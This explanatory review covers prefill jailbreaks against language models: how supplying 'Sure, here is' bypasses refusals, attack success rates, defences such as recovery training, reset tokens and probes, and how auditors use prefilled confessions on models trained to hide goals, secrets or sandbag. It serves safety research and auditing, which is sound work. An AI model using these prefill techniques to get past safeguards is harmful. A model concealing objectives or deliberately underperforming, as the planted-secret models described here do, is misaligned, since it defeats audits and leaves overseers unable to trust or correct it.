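# Training language models to resist prefilled jailbreaks, and what it does to audits that rely on prefilling

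## What prefilling is and why attackers and auditors both use it

Prefilling means writing the first words of a language model's reply and leaving the model to write the rest. Software developers use it mainly to get output in a fixed format. Attackers use it to get answers the model would normally refuse to give. Auditors, who look for goals or behaviour that a model's developer doesn't want or doesn't know about, use it to get a model to state something it conceals. Developers can train models to stop following attackers' prefills, but this training may also make prefilling less useful to auditors.

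### How a chat model writes a reply

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software that runs the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. At each step, the tokens already in the reply are part of the input, just like the user's question.

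Chat is a layer of formatting on top of this. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". A set of formatting rules called the chat template turns the list of messages into one long transcript. Markers in the transcript show where each message starts and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant (the model's own role) or the system (a role that carries the developer's instructions). To get a reply, the software ends the transcript with the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there.

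*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages of training that make the continuation read like an answer. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in books, news articles, code and web forums. In post-training, the developer trains it on dialogues between a user and an assistant so that the assistant's replies are helpful and accurate. Fine-tuning is the general term for this kind of further training of an existing model on a more specific set of examples.

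The markers are more reliable than ordinary text. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most modern templates, the boundaries between messages are special tokens that only the template can insert. If a user types the same characters, the software converts them to ordinary text. A model could therefore work out any message's role just by looking back to the last genuine marker.

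But the assistant marker shows only that the text after it belongs to the assistant's message, not who wrote it, and anyone who controls the transcript can put text there. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use this in the experiments in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, which place the same text in an assistant, user or system message so that only the role differs. The model need not have written the text. In a prefill, the software also omits the token that would close the assistant's message, so no marker separates the supplied text from the model's first token.

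A prefill can only be detected from its wording or from information outside the transcript. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that the entropy of post-trained models' next-token predictions, a standard measure of uncertainty, is three to four times lower when the preceding text is their own than when it comes from elsewhere. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, added an outside check because the transcript alone could not show whether it had been altered. Its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models) now verifies that a returned block of the model's reasoning comes with the same messages that produced it.

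### A harmless prefill

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a help page for older Claude models, gives an example in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour. The developer starts the reply by saying that an AI has no favourite colour, but that if it had to pick, "it would be green because". The model then gives reasons for liking green. The developer had chosen the colour, whether or not the model would have picked it, and the model supplied what usually follows such an opening.

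In everyday use, a program that needs a reply in JSON, a common data format, can supply the opening bracket and the name of the first field so that the model fills in the field without any preamble. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* offers a setting, still in beta, that makes the model start its answer with the caller's text. Claude models from version 4.6 on no longer accept prefills, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs the model can write whatever they like after the assistant marker without going through a provider.

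### Skipping the refusal

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Refusals usually begin with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies to 330 harmful instructions began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

An attacker who can prefill sends a request that the model would refuse and writes "Sure, here is" where the refusal would begin. An opening like this, which already starts to comply, is called a harmful prefix. The attacker doesn't need to change the request, write an elaborate prompt or know how to optimise one.

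Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested prefill attacks on open-weight models from six providers. They tried 23 kinds of prefill, each in five variants, on 179 plainly harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. Among six large recent models, the most effective single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for several others, including Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. When a request counted as a success if any of the 23 kinds worked, the rate was close to 100% for nearly every model and 75% for the most robust of the six, Qwen3-Next Thinking.

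That last count favors the attacker, who gets 115 tries at each request. Struppek and colleagues therefore also gave the models 115 tries without a prefill, and DeepSeek-R1 produced at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Prefilling could raise that rate by at most 17 percentage points. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next show the effect of prefilling more clearly, because they refused most reliably without it.

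### Skipping the denial

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without admitting it. In an alignment audit, auditors investigate whether a model has such goals, or other behaviours that its developer does not want or know of. The obvious first step is to ask the model, but it may deny them.

Auditors also face a difficulty that attackers do not, because nobody can tell from reading a confession whether it is true. A harmful answer can be recognised from its text, so Struppek and colleagues could use two classifier models to score the replies. To check confessions when comparing audit methods, researchers use planted-secret models, which they have trained to have a known secret or hidden behaviour (the usual term is "model organism").

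Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one such model. Developers often train chat models against a reward model, a second AI that scores replies in place of a human judge. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate, and taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that they were real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of odd habits. At first it admitted this aim freely, so to make the audit worth doing, the researchers also trained it never to admit it, a step known as concealment training.

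Several teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. One of their tactics was to start its answer with an unfinished, made-up private note in which the model reminds itself not to mention something. The model sometimes completed the note by writing that it was taking care not to mention reward models.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The auditor asks for the secret and starts the model's reply with "My secret is:". This is a prefilled confession, an opening that begins to admit what the model hides. The model would normally decline to reveal the word, but the reply is already past the point where it would decline, so the most likely continuation is the secret. Prefilling was among the most effective methods that Cywiński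 and colleagues tried.

Attacks and audits are not always easy to tell apart. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) lists prefills that jailbreak models alongside prefills that recover hints of hidden objectives. It also describes researchers using prefills to get DeepSeek-R1 to discuss political topics it had been trained not to discuss, which could count as an attack or an audit depending on what one thinks of that training.

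### The same quantity twice

Write x for the whole transcript up to the point where the reply begins. In an ordinary reply the model generates every token from the first one on. With a prefill of k tokens, as Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, set it out, those k tokens are fixed and the model's own generation starts at token k + 1. What matters to anyone who prefills is the probability of a continuation given the prompt and the first k tokens:

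P(continuation | x, first k tokens)

The attacker and the auditor fill in the blanks differently:

P(harmful answer | harmful request, "Sure, here is")

P(true secret | question about the secret, "My secret is:")

To see why prefilling has such a large effect, split the probability of a complete reply into two factors:

P(opening and continuation | x) = P(opening | x) × P(continuation | x, opening)

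Suppose a hypothetical model begins with "Sure, here is" in one of every 10,000 replies to some harmful request, and gives a harmful answer nine times out of ten after that opening. A user who only makes the request will get a harmful answer this way about nine times in 100,000. A user who prefills the opening will get one nine times in ten. The model is the same in both cases, but without the prefill it rarely produces the opening that leads to a harmful answer. The same reasoning applies to a model that almost never begins a reply with "My secret is:" but would name the secret if it did.

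Qi and colleagues call safety training shallow when it works mainly on the first factor. Yang and colleagues studied what happens inside the model as a harmful prefix gets longer, using a technique that translates the model's internal states into words from its vocabulary. The signal associated with refusing falls to the level found for harmless requests, while the signal associated with harm weakens but stays detectable. So the model still represents the harmful content when it complies, but the link from that information to a refusal has weakened.

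A high value of the second factor does not by itself show that the prefill caused the model to comply or confess, since the model might have done so anyway. For attacks, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) therefore measures the probability that the model complies given the request and the prefill, minus the probability that it complies given the request alone. An auditor can calculate the same difference for disclosure. For Anthropic's planted-secret model, the difference would have been near zero before concealment training, because the model confessed to anyone who asked.

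Unlike an attacker, an auditor needs to know whether what the model says about itself is true. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and prefilled the start of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips" and planned how to keep this quiet. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that training gave the model this goal. Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover, and the model seems to have supplied what a fictional AI would say, much as it supplied reasons for liking green. An auditor therefore needs to know both the disclosure rate, which is the share of attempts in which a model that has a secret states it, and the false disclosure rate, which is the share in which a model states a secret it does not have.

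A developer wants the attacker's continuation to fail and the auditor's to succeed. The same parameters produce both probabilities, and the developer can lower the first only by changing those parameters or by adding something around the model. A model trained to break off after harmful prefixes might learn to stop when the text is harmful, or it might learn to abandon any opening that departs from what it would normally have written. Both lessons fit training examples that contain only harmful prefixes, but only the second, broader one would stop prefilled confessions from working. The two probabilities have different conditions, and nothing in the mathematics forces them to move together, so it takes experiments on trained models to find out which lesson they learned. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides two useful terms for this. Prefill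 detection is a model's ability to say, when asked, that it did not write the text in its own turn. Prefill resistance is its tendency to depart from the direction a prefill sets, whether or not it says why.

If harmful prefixes keep working, people can use the resulting answers to hurt others. The danger is greatest with open-weight models, because whoever runs one can switch off any filter around it. But auditors also use prefilled confessions as an easy way to catch a hidden objective. If these stop working, a model could pass an audit it should have failed and harm the people who rely on it.

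## Training a model to recover from a harmful prefix

In 2024 Qi and colleagues explained why a few supplied words could defeat safety training. They compared models before and after safety training and found that the two differed mainly in how they began a reply. They then devised recovery training, which teaches a model to return to a refusal after a reply has started harmfully. Several later teams have built on this method or compared their own methods with it.

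### Why safety training stops after a few tokens

Qi and colleagues worked with two pairs of models. Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B are base models, which have gone through pre-training only. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT are the aligned versions, which Meta and Google trained further to answer users and refuse harmful requests. To find out where in a reply an aligned model departs from its base model, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two at each token. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

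KL at position t = Σ π_aligned(v | x, y<t) × log [ π_aligned(v | x, y<t) / π_base(v | x, y<t) ]

Here x is the transcript up to the start of the reply, y<t is the part of the reply before position t, and π(v | …) is the probability that a model assigns to v as the next token. The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model can only start to refuse or start to comply. If the aligned model gives these probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 2.0. If both models give them 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence is zero, and safety training has not changed the probabilities at that position.

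Qi and colleagues calculated the divergence along 330 harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next token much as the base model would.

Without a prefill, the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B answered 68.6% and 85.4% of the harmful requests. When the reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, about as low as those of the aligned models. A base model has already learned from its training text how a refusal continues, so safety training can make a model look safe just by teaching it to start one.

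In the last test, Qi and colleagues prefilled the aligned models' responses with more and more tokens of a harmful answer, and the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. They contrast this shallow safety alignment with deep safety alignment, in which the model can still refuse after a harmful start.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse after a harmful opening. People who write example replies don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning, which scores replies the model generates, doesn't help much either. Once the model opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it almost never gets a low score for continuing one.

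Shallow training is also easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six parameter updates. The fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens of its responses.

### Recovery training step by step

Recovery training adds the cases missing from the data, which are responses that begin with harmful content and then switch to a refusal. Each example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The developer cuts h after k tokens and trains the model to continue with r.

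The length of the harmful prefix, k, varies between examples. Half the time k is 0, so the example is an ordinary refusal with no prefix. Otherwise k is drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 100. If k were fixed, the model could learn to recover only at that position.

Qi and colleagues used 256 triples. They trained the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat further because Meta had not released what they needed to repeat its safety training from the beginning. A model trained only on refusals may start refusing everything, so they mixed in everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. As target answers, they used Llama-2-7B-Chat's own responses to these instructions from before the new training, so that the model would keep answering harmless requests as it had.

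The training adjusts the model's parameters to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = α × E[ −log π_θ(r | x, h≤k) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −log π_θ(y′ | x′) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ for the probabilities that the model assigns with those parameters.
- h≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer.
- x′ is a harmless instruction, and y′ is the original model's answer to it.
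- E[…] is an average: over the triples and the random values of k in the first term, and over the harmless examples in the second.
- −log turns a probability into a penalty, which is 0 when the model is certain of the right text and grows as the probability falls.
- α sets the balance between the two terms. Qi and colleagues chose 0.2, which gives the harmless examples four times the weight of the triples.

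The harmful tokens appear only after the vertical bar, so the model reads them but the loss doesn't train it to write them. None of the harmless examples begin with a prefill, so the training data contain no openings that the model should continue, and an auditor's prefill works only if the model continues it.

### One example by hand

For example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's house. The harmful answer begins "Sure, here is" and goes on to give instructions. The refusal is "I cannot help with that." If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token and k comes out as 4, the harmful answer is cut after "is", and the model has to learn to follow "Sure, here is" with "I cannot help with that." Ordinary training data don't contain this sequence, because no human writer would produce it and an aligned model would hardly ever generate it.

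The probabilities in this example are invented. After "Sure, here is", the model assigns "I" a probability of 0.001. It then assigns "cannot" 0.5 and the rest of the refusal 0.5 in total. The penalties are 6.9, 0.7 and 0.7, which add up to 8.3. If k had been 0, the model would have been at the start of its reply, where it already refuses. The three probabilities there would be 0.95, 0.98 and 0.5, and the penalties would total about 0.8. Multiplying by α gives contributions to the loss of 1.7 with the prefix and 0.15 without it.

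Most of the penalty in the k = 4 case comes from a single token, the "I" where the reply switches from complying to refusing. Training raises the correct token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to one minus the token's current probability. That difference is 0.999 for "I" after "Sure, here is", compared with 0.05 for "I" at the start of the reply.

Suppose repeated updates raise the probability of "I" after "Sure, here is" to 0.9. All other tokens at that position then share the remaining 0.1, including the one that would have begun the instructions. If the instructions used to follow this opening nine times in ten, they can now follow it directly at most one time in ten. Training with other values of k teaches the model to recover in the same way further into the answer.

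The same arithmetic may explain why ordinary safety training is shallow. After "I cannot", even a base model predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so those later tokens produce little penalty and little change. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this. If the base model gives each later token of the training reply a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its predictions at those positions, which controls how much training can change them, is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant, and so approaches zero as ε does.

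Real text is less predictable than the theorem assumes. Lyu and colleagues argue that probabilities of around 0.5 are high for open-ended language, since there are many ways to word the same thing. But when ε is 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1 and the bound no longer restricts anything. The theorem gives a plausible reason for the pattern Qi and colleagues measured, but it doesn't predict how strong the pattern should be in an actual model.

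### What the training achieved

Qi and colleagues repeated the prefill attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after recovery training.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers, so the training affected later parts of the reply too. The training helped less against an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to the user's request. That attack's success rate on the same 330 requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

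The training made the model slightly less useful in general. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval would not detect a new tendency to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

All the prefixes in the table are also well within the 100 tokens that the model was trained on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested recovery-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B on much longer prefixes, with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful answers. At 500 tokens the models refused only about 40% of the time on average. The Gemma model refused somewhat more often, between 47% and 61% of the time on four sets of requests, where the untreated model hardly ever refused. These figures may understate recovery a little, because the researchers looked for stock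 refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens and would have missed refusals that came later or were worded differently.

They also found that recovery training wears off easily. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, with no harmful examples, the Gemma model's refusal rate under 100-token prefixes dropped from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had reported that their model held up better than the original under harmless fine-tuning. The two results are compatible, since a model can lose less safety than the original did and still lose a lot. Users often fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes and could remove the protection without meaning to.

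### Practising the turn at every position

With recovery training, the model practises one turn each time it sees a harmful answer. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, added a term to the loss that makes it practise at every token:

−log π_θ(r | x, h≤k) − Σ_t log π_θ("Sorry" | x, h<t)

The first part is the recovery-training term, in which the harmful answer can be cut off at any point. The second part trains the model to predict "Sorry" as the next token at every position in the same answer, so a harmful answer of 200 tokens gives 200 positions at which the model is trained to break off.

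Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B with each part separately and with both together, then tried six attacks. Two of the attacks require access to the model itself, not just the prompt. On average, these two succeeded 84.5% of the time after standard safety training, 30.5% after training with harmful prefixes alone, and 3.0% after training with both parts. The corresponding averages for the four attacks that work through the prompt were 63.6%, 55.8% and 11.8%.

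One of the four hides the harmful request in a programming task. Training on harmful prefixes alone didn't reduce its success rate, which was 86% before and 88% after. Training with both parts lowered it to 21.5%. So a model that has learned to recover from harmful prose will not necessarily recover from harmful text in another form. But the six attacks don't include an ordinary prefill attack. The only prefill that Yuan and colleagues describe starts with an apology and then switches to compliance, and their model stayed safe on every request they tried it with.

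The extra practice made the model much more likely to refuse harmless questions. XSTest is a set of questions that sound harmful but aren't, such as how to kill a Python program. The share the model refused rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. When Yuan and colleagues added 200 XSTest questions to the training data and tested on the others, the refusal rate fell to 18.0%, while average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The training and test questions came from the same set, so this fix may work less well on other kinds of harmless questions. But it does show that a model can learn when not to break off from examples in its training data.

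### Taking back what has been said

After recovery training, the harmful opening stays in the reply and the refusal follows it. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) let the model withdraw the opening by adding a reset token to its vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software shows the user only the text that comes after it. The model can still read the earlier text while it writes the new reply.

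In the first of two training stages, the model reads a request and an unsafe opening and learns to write the reset token followed by a safe reply. A safety classifier checks that the opening already contains something unsafe, whereas Qi and colleagues cut their harmful answers at random. After this stage alone, Llama-3-8B used the reset token in only 0.2% of its replies to a set of harmful test requests, and Gemma-2-2B in 2.4%.

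The second stage trains the model on pairs of replies, one better and one worse. In some pairs, the better reply opens unsafely, resets and then answers safely, while the worse one continues unsafely. In others, the better reply is safe throughout, while the worse one starts safely, resets partway through and then becomes unsafe. This second kind of pair is meant to discourage needless resets. After this stage, Llama reset in about half of its replies to the test requests and Gemma in about 60%, including some replies that had started safely. Both models almost never reset on requests unrelated to safety.

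Prefilling attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time against Llama with the reset token, compared with 85.0% against Llama trained on the same data without it. For Gemma, the rates were 11.6% and 50.4%. Zhang, Chi and colleagues point out that they did not train the models against this attack. They did not train on these particular prefills, but the first stage of training teaches the model to recover from unsafe openings it is given, which is the situation a prefill attack creates.

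On the harmful test requests, resets also delayed the first visible word by about a second and reduced the number of useful tokens produced per second by 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this delay with little loss of safety.

A bigger limitation is that Zhang, Chi and colleagues assume an attacker can't change how likely the model is to produce the reset token. A company can enforce that on its own servers, but someone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks each token and can exclude the reset token. Prefilling is also easiest on open-weight models. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) refines the idea by having the model name the type of violation and then back up by a chosen number of tokens instead of starting over. That saves time, but the model still depends on special tokens and on software that acts on them.

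### Using the start of the turn again

Any-Depth Alignment, a method from Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, works without changing the model's parameters. It uses the shallowness of safety training, which teaches a model to refuse right after the marker that opens an assistant message. The software inserts that marker again in the middle of a reply, which returns the model to the point where it usually refuses, now with the harmful text in its context.

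In one version, the software pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the reply so far. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and ends the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply. With 500 tokens of harmful prefill, Gemma-2-9B refused between 79% and 94% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill without the method, and more than 95% of the time after a 500-token prefill with it.

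In the other version, the model writes nothing extra. The software inserts the marker, reads the model's internal state there and passes it to a linear probe. The probe is a simple classifier that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained on harmful and harmless conversations. If it detects harm, the reply stops. This version kept the refusal rate near 100% for every open-weight model they tested, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. On Gemma-2-9B, it wrongly stopped 0.4% of replies to XSTest's harmless questions. Fine-tuning also weakened this version much less than it weakened recovery training. After 1,000 steps on harmless data, the probe still caught more than 99% of 100-token prefixes.

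Comparing the probe with recovery training is a little unfair, because a recovery-trained model has to abandon the harmful reply on its own, while the probe only has to recognise that several hundred tokens of text are harmful. A separate IBM classifier, reading the same text, caught between 95.6% and 99.6% of the 500-token prefixes. The probe's advantage is speed, since it takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, while a separate classifier takes nearly half a second on a 10,000-token reply.

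Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who runs the model can switch the check off. The method therefore suits companies that serve a model from their own computers, and such a company could switch the check off for an auditor. It does not protect an open-weight model that an attacker is running, because the attacker can disable anything outside the model's parameters.

### Open-weight models in 2026

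In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, published tests of 50 open-weight models. Prefilling got harmful answers from every model, often with success rates above 95%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in one Qwen3 family they were less safe.

Some newer models resisted prefilling better, but only partly. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, the attack succeeded on only 25% of requests, compared with at least 99% when they prefilled the final answer. Several other reasoning models gave the harmful content in their reasoning and then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks because the harmful content in the reasoning was typically well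 organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code.

Attack success in the study also depended heavily on the choice of prefill. Across six large models, a generic agreement to help worked on 19.6% of requests on average, while the most effective kind of prefill worked on 73.7%. Testing a new defence with one stock prefill can therefore make it look much stronger than it is. For instance, *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports that a new form of safety training cut prefill attack success on Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 6.74% to 1.86%, but the prefix was just the word "Sure!", which the model already resisted well before the training.

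Struppek and colleagues did not sort the models by whether their developers had used recovery training, so their rates measure how exposed released models are, not how well the method works. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the method in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that safety training is unfinished rather than shallow, because the training signal later in a reply is too weak to complete the changes that begin at the start.

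To find the unfinished places, Bach and colleagues looked for tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words, and few are harmful in themselves. Even so, making these tokens less likely during generation reduced the success of a four-token prefill on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. This required running the base model alongside the aligned one, so they also built the penalty into training.

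On Llama-2-7B-Chat, their training brought prefill attack success down from 23.0% to 0.5%. Recovery training brought it down to 0.8%, which is practically the same. On newer models their method left more attacks working:

| Model | Attack success before | After Bach and colleagues' training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |

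The side-by-side comparison covers only Llama-2, so it is unknown whether recovery training would do better or worse on the other models. The best-known evidence for recovery training comes from a 2023 model that was easier to protect in these tests, so rates of 3% or 4% may not carry over to current models. Rates from different papers also cannot be compared directly. Llama-2-7B-Chat starts at 23.0% here but at 42% to 57% in Qi and colleagues' tests, because the prefills and the ways of judging success differ.

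General improvements in safety training make some models, but not all, more resistant to prefill attacks. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method aimed at attacks in the user's prompt. The method also reduced the average success rate of prefill attacks from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models and several prefix lengths. But the rate for Llama-3-8B stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%, and the paper concludes that some models may need training aimed specifically at prefills.

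This training has broadened since 2024. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* trains models on prefills from all 23 of Struppek and colleagues' categories, whereas Qi and colleagues used the beginnings of harmful answers. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies recovery training to a model's reasoning. Half of its training examples begin with misleading reasoning from another model, which leads towards an unsafe answer if the request is harmful. For harmless requests, the reasoning comes from an overcautious model and leads towards a needless refusal, and the trained model has to overcome it and help. Training on these harmless requests should reduce needless refusals, but it also teaches the model to abandon supplied text that isn't harmful.

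Lyu and colleagues argue that harmful text can appear anywhere in a reply, even after a long refusal, and that the model may then continue from it. They therefore propose teaching models to recover wherever harmful text occurs, rather than only extending recovery further from the start of the reply. Their method trains a model on the placements from which it is currently most likely to continue harmfully. In their tests, this made models more robust to harmful text in the middle of a reply and was competitive with other methods against ordinary prefills.

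### What a prefill does inside a model

A model might comply after a prefill because the prefill switches off a safety mechanism, or because the model is just continuing the text. Kwon (2026) investigated this question in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, using small open-weight models, mostly Qwen2.5-1.5B. Starting that model's reply with "Sure, here is" reduced its refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe of its internal state at the end of the request rated the requests it complied with after the prefill as no less harmful than those it refused without the prefill.

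Kwon notes that the prefill could not have changed that rating, because a model processes the request before the reply. But the result does rule out the possibility that the model complied because it had failed to recognise the requests as harmful.

Kwon then tried to restore the refusals by adding the internal signal for harm to different parts of the reply. Adding it across the first half, including the prefill, restored refusals for 42% of requests, as many as adding it across the whole reply. Adding it across the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. Adding it only at the very start restored 9%. So refusal depends on the signal early in the reply, though not at a single token.

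A language model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. In the most informative experiment, Kwon blocked attention to the prefill while the model wrote the first few tokens of its own, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When a similar amount of attention to other parts of the transcript was blocked instead, refusals were at 1%. On its own, this could mean that a safety mechanism started working again once the prefill stopped suppressing it.

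But Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of the model, which has had no safety training and so has no such mechanism to suppress. Harmful content fell there too, from 64% of replies to 25%, and stayed at 64% when Kwon blocked attention elsewhere. A base model with 7 billion parameters gave nearly the same result. Safety training made some difference, since the aligned model moved more of the freed probability to refusal words than the base model did. But most of the prefill's effect came from a language model's ordinary tendency to continue the text it has, and a prefilled confession relies on that tendency too.

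## Using prefills to uncover what a model conceals

A model may complete a prefilled confession even when it has nothing to confess, so auditors treat the prefill as one step in a longer procedure. Researchers have tested prefills on models with planted secrets, models with secret instructions in their prompts, and released models that their developers trained to avoid certain subjects.

### The audit procedure

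An auditor begins with a question whose truthful answer would reveal what the model conceals. Since the auditor usually doesn't know what that is, the question has to be general. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues used the same wording to ask about secret objectives, regardless of which task the model had been working on.

The auditor then writes several openings for the reply, each of which has to stop before revealing the secret. "My secret is that I try to please reward models" would be useless, because the auditor has already written the confession and the model can only elaborate on it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) turned each question into the beginning of a statement and were careful to add no information of their own.

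Next, the model continues from each opening. The software can pick the most probable token every time, which gives one continuation per opening, or sample tokens according to their probabilities, which shows over repeated runs how often each answer comes up. Cywiński and colleagues picked the most probable token when they scored prefills. Li and colleagues ran each interrogation ten times and counted a detail as disclosed if it appeared in at least five runs.

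The auditor also needs a control, ideally a version of the same model from before it could have learned the secret. If the control outputs the same secret after the same prefill, the prefill is probably producing the answer.

An example from Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, shows how misleading a result can be without a control. They trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do maths like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. After the model answered a problem, they had it write the user's next message, a technique known as user-turn sampling. The imagined user called the answer wrong 77% of the time when it was wrong, but also 40% of the time when it was right. The 77% figure alone would therefore overstate the evidence that the model knew its answer was wrong.

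Finally, the auditor checks whether the model's behavior matches its confession. If the confession is that the model assumes the user is a woman, the auditor can ask ordinary dietary questions without a prefill and see whether the advice is tailored to women. If it is that the model tries to please reward models that favor chocolate in recipes, the auditor can see whether the model adds chocolate where it doesn't belong.

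### Three planted secrets

Cywiński and colleagues tested prefills on three kinds of model trained to keep a secret. One kind, called Taboo, hints at a secret word. To make it, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations in which a user tries to guess the word, and on another 150 examples that taught it not to reveal the word when someone demanded it. They made separate versions for "gold", "moon" and "flag". The word never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

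The User Gender model, also built on Gemma 2 9B, behaves as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman. It learned this from 500 questions on subjects like how much iron the user should eat, paired with answers that always suit the same gender. In 150 further examples, the assistant says it can't tell the user's gender. After training on these, the model often confused "my gender" with "your gender", so the researchers added 75 examples in which the assistant explains that an AI has no gender.

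The Secret Side Constraint model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Its prompts contain an ordinary question and a second instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits people can't read at a glance. One such instruction is to write the answer as a telegram. About 43,000 examples taught the model to follow these instructions, and 5,000 taught it not to reveal them.

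Before the audit, Cywiński and colleagues checked that each model had learned its secret. They gave the User Gender model 400 two-choice questions whose correct answers depend on the user's gender, and it did about as well as the original Gemma did when told the gender. Many models with planted secrets lack this kind of evidence. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that researchers often can't verify that such a model believes the opposite of what it says. If a method fails to extract the secret, that may be because the model never believed it. Cywiński and colleagues' test shows that the information is in the model and affects its answers, though it doesn't settle what the model believes.

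The researchers used a weaker language model to audit each model because people who audit the most capable models will probably have to rely on less capable ones for help. Gemma 3 4B audited the two Gemma models. Llama 3.1 8B audited the Secret Side Constraint model because it can't decode Base64 and so couldn't read the secret on its own.

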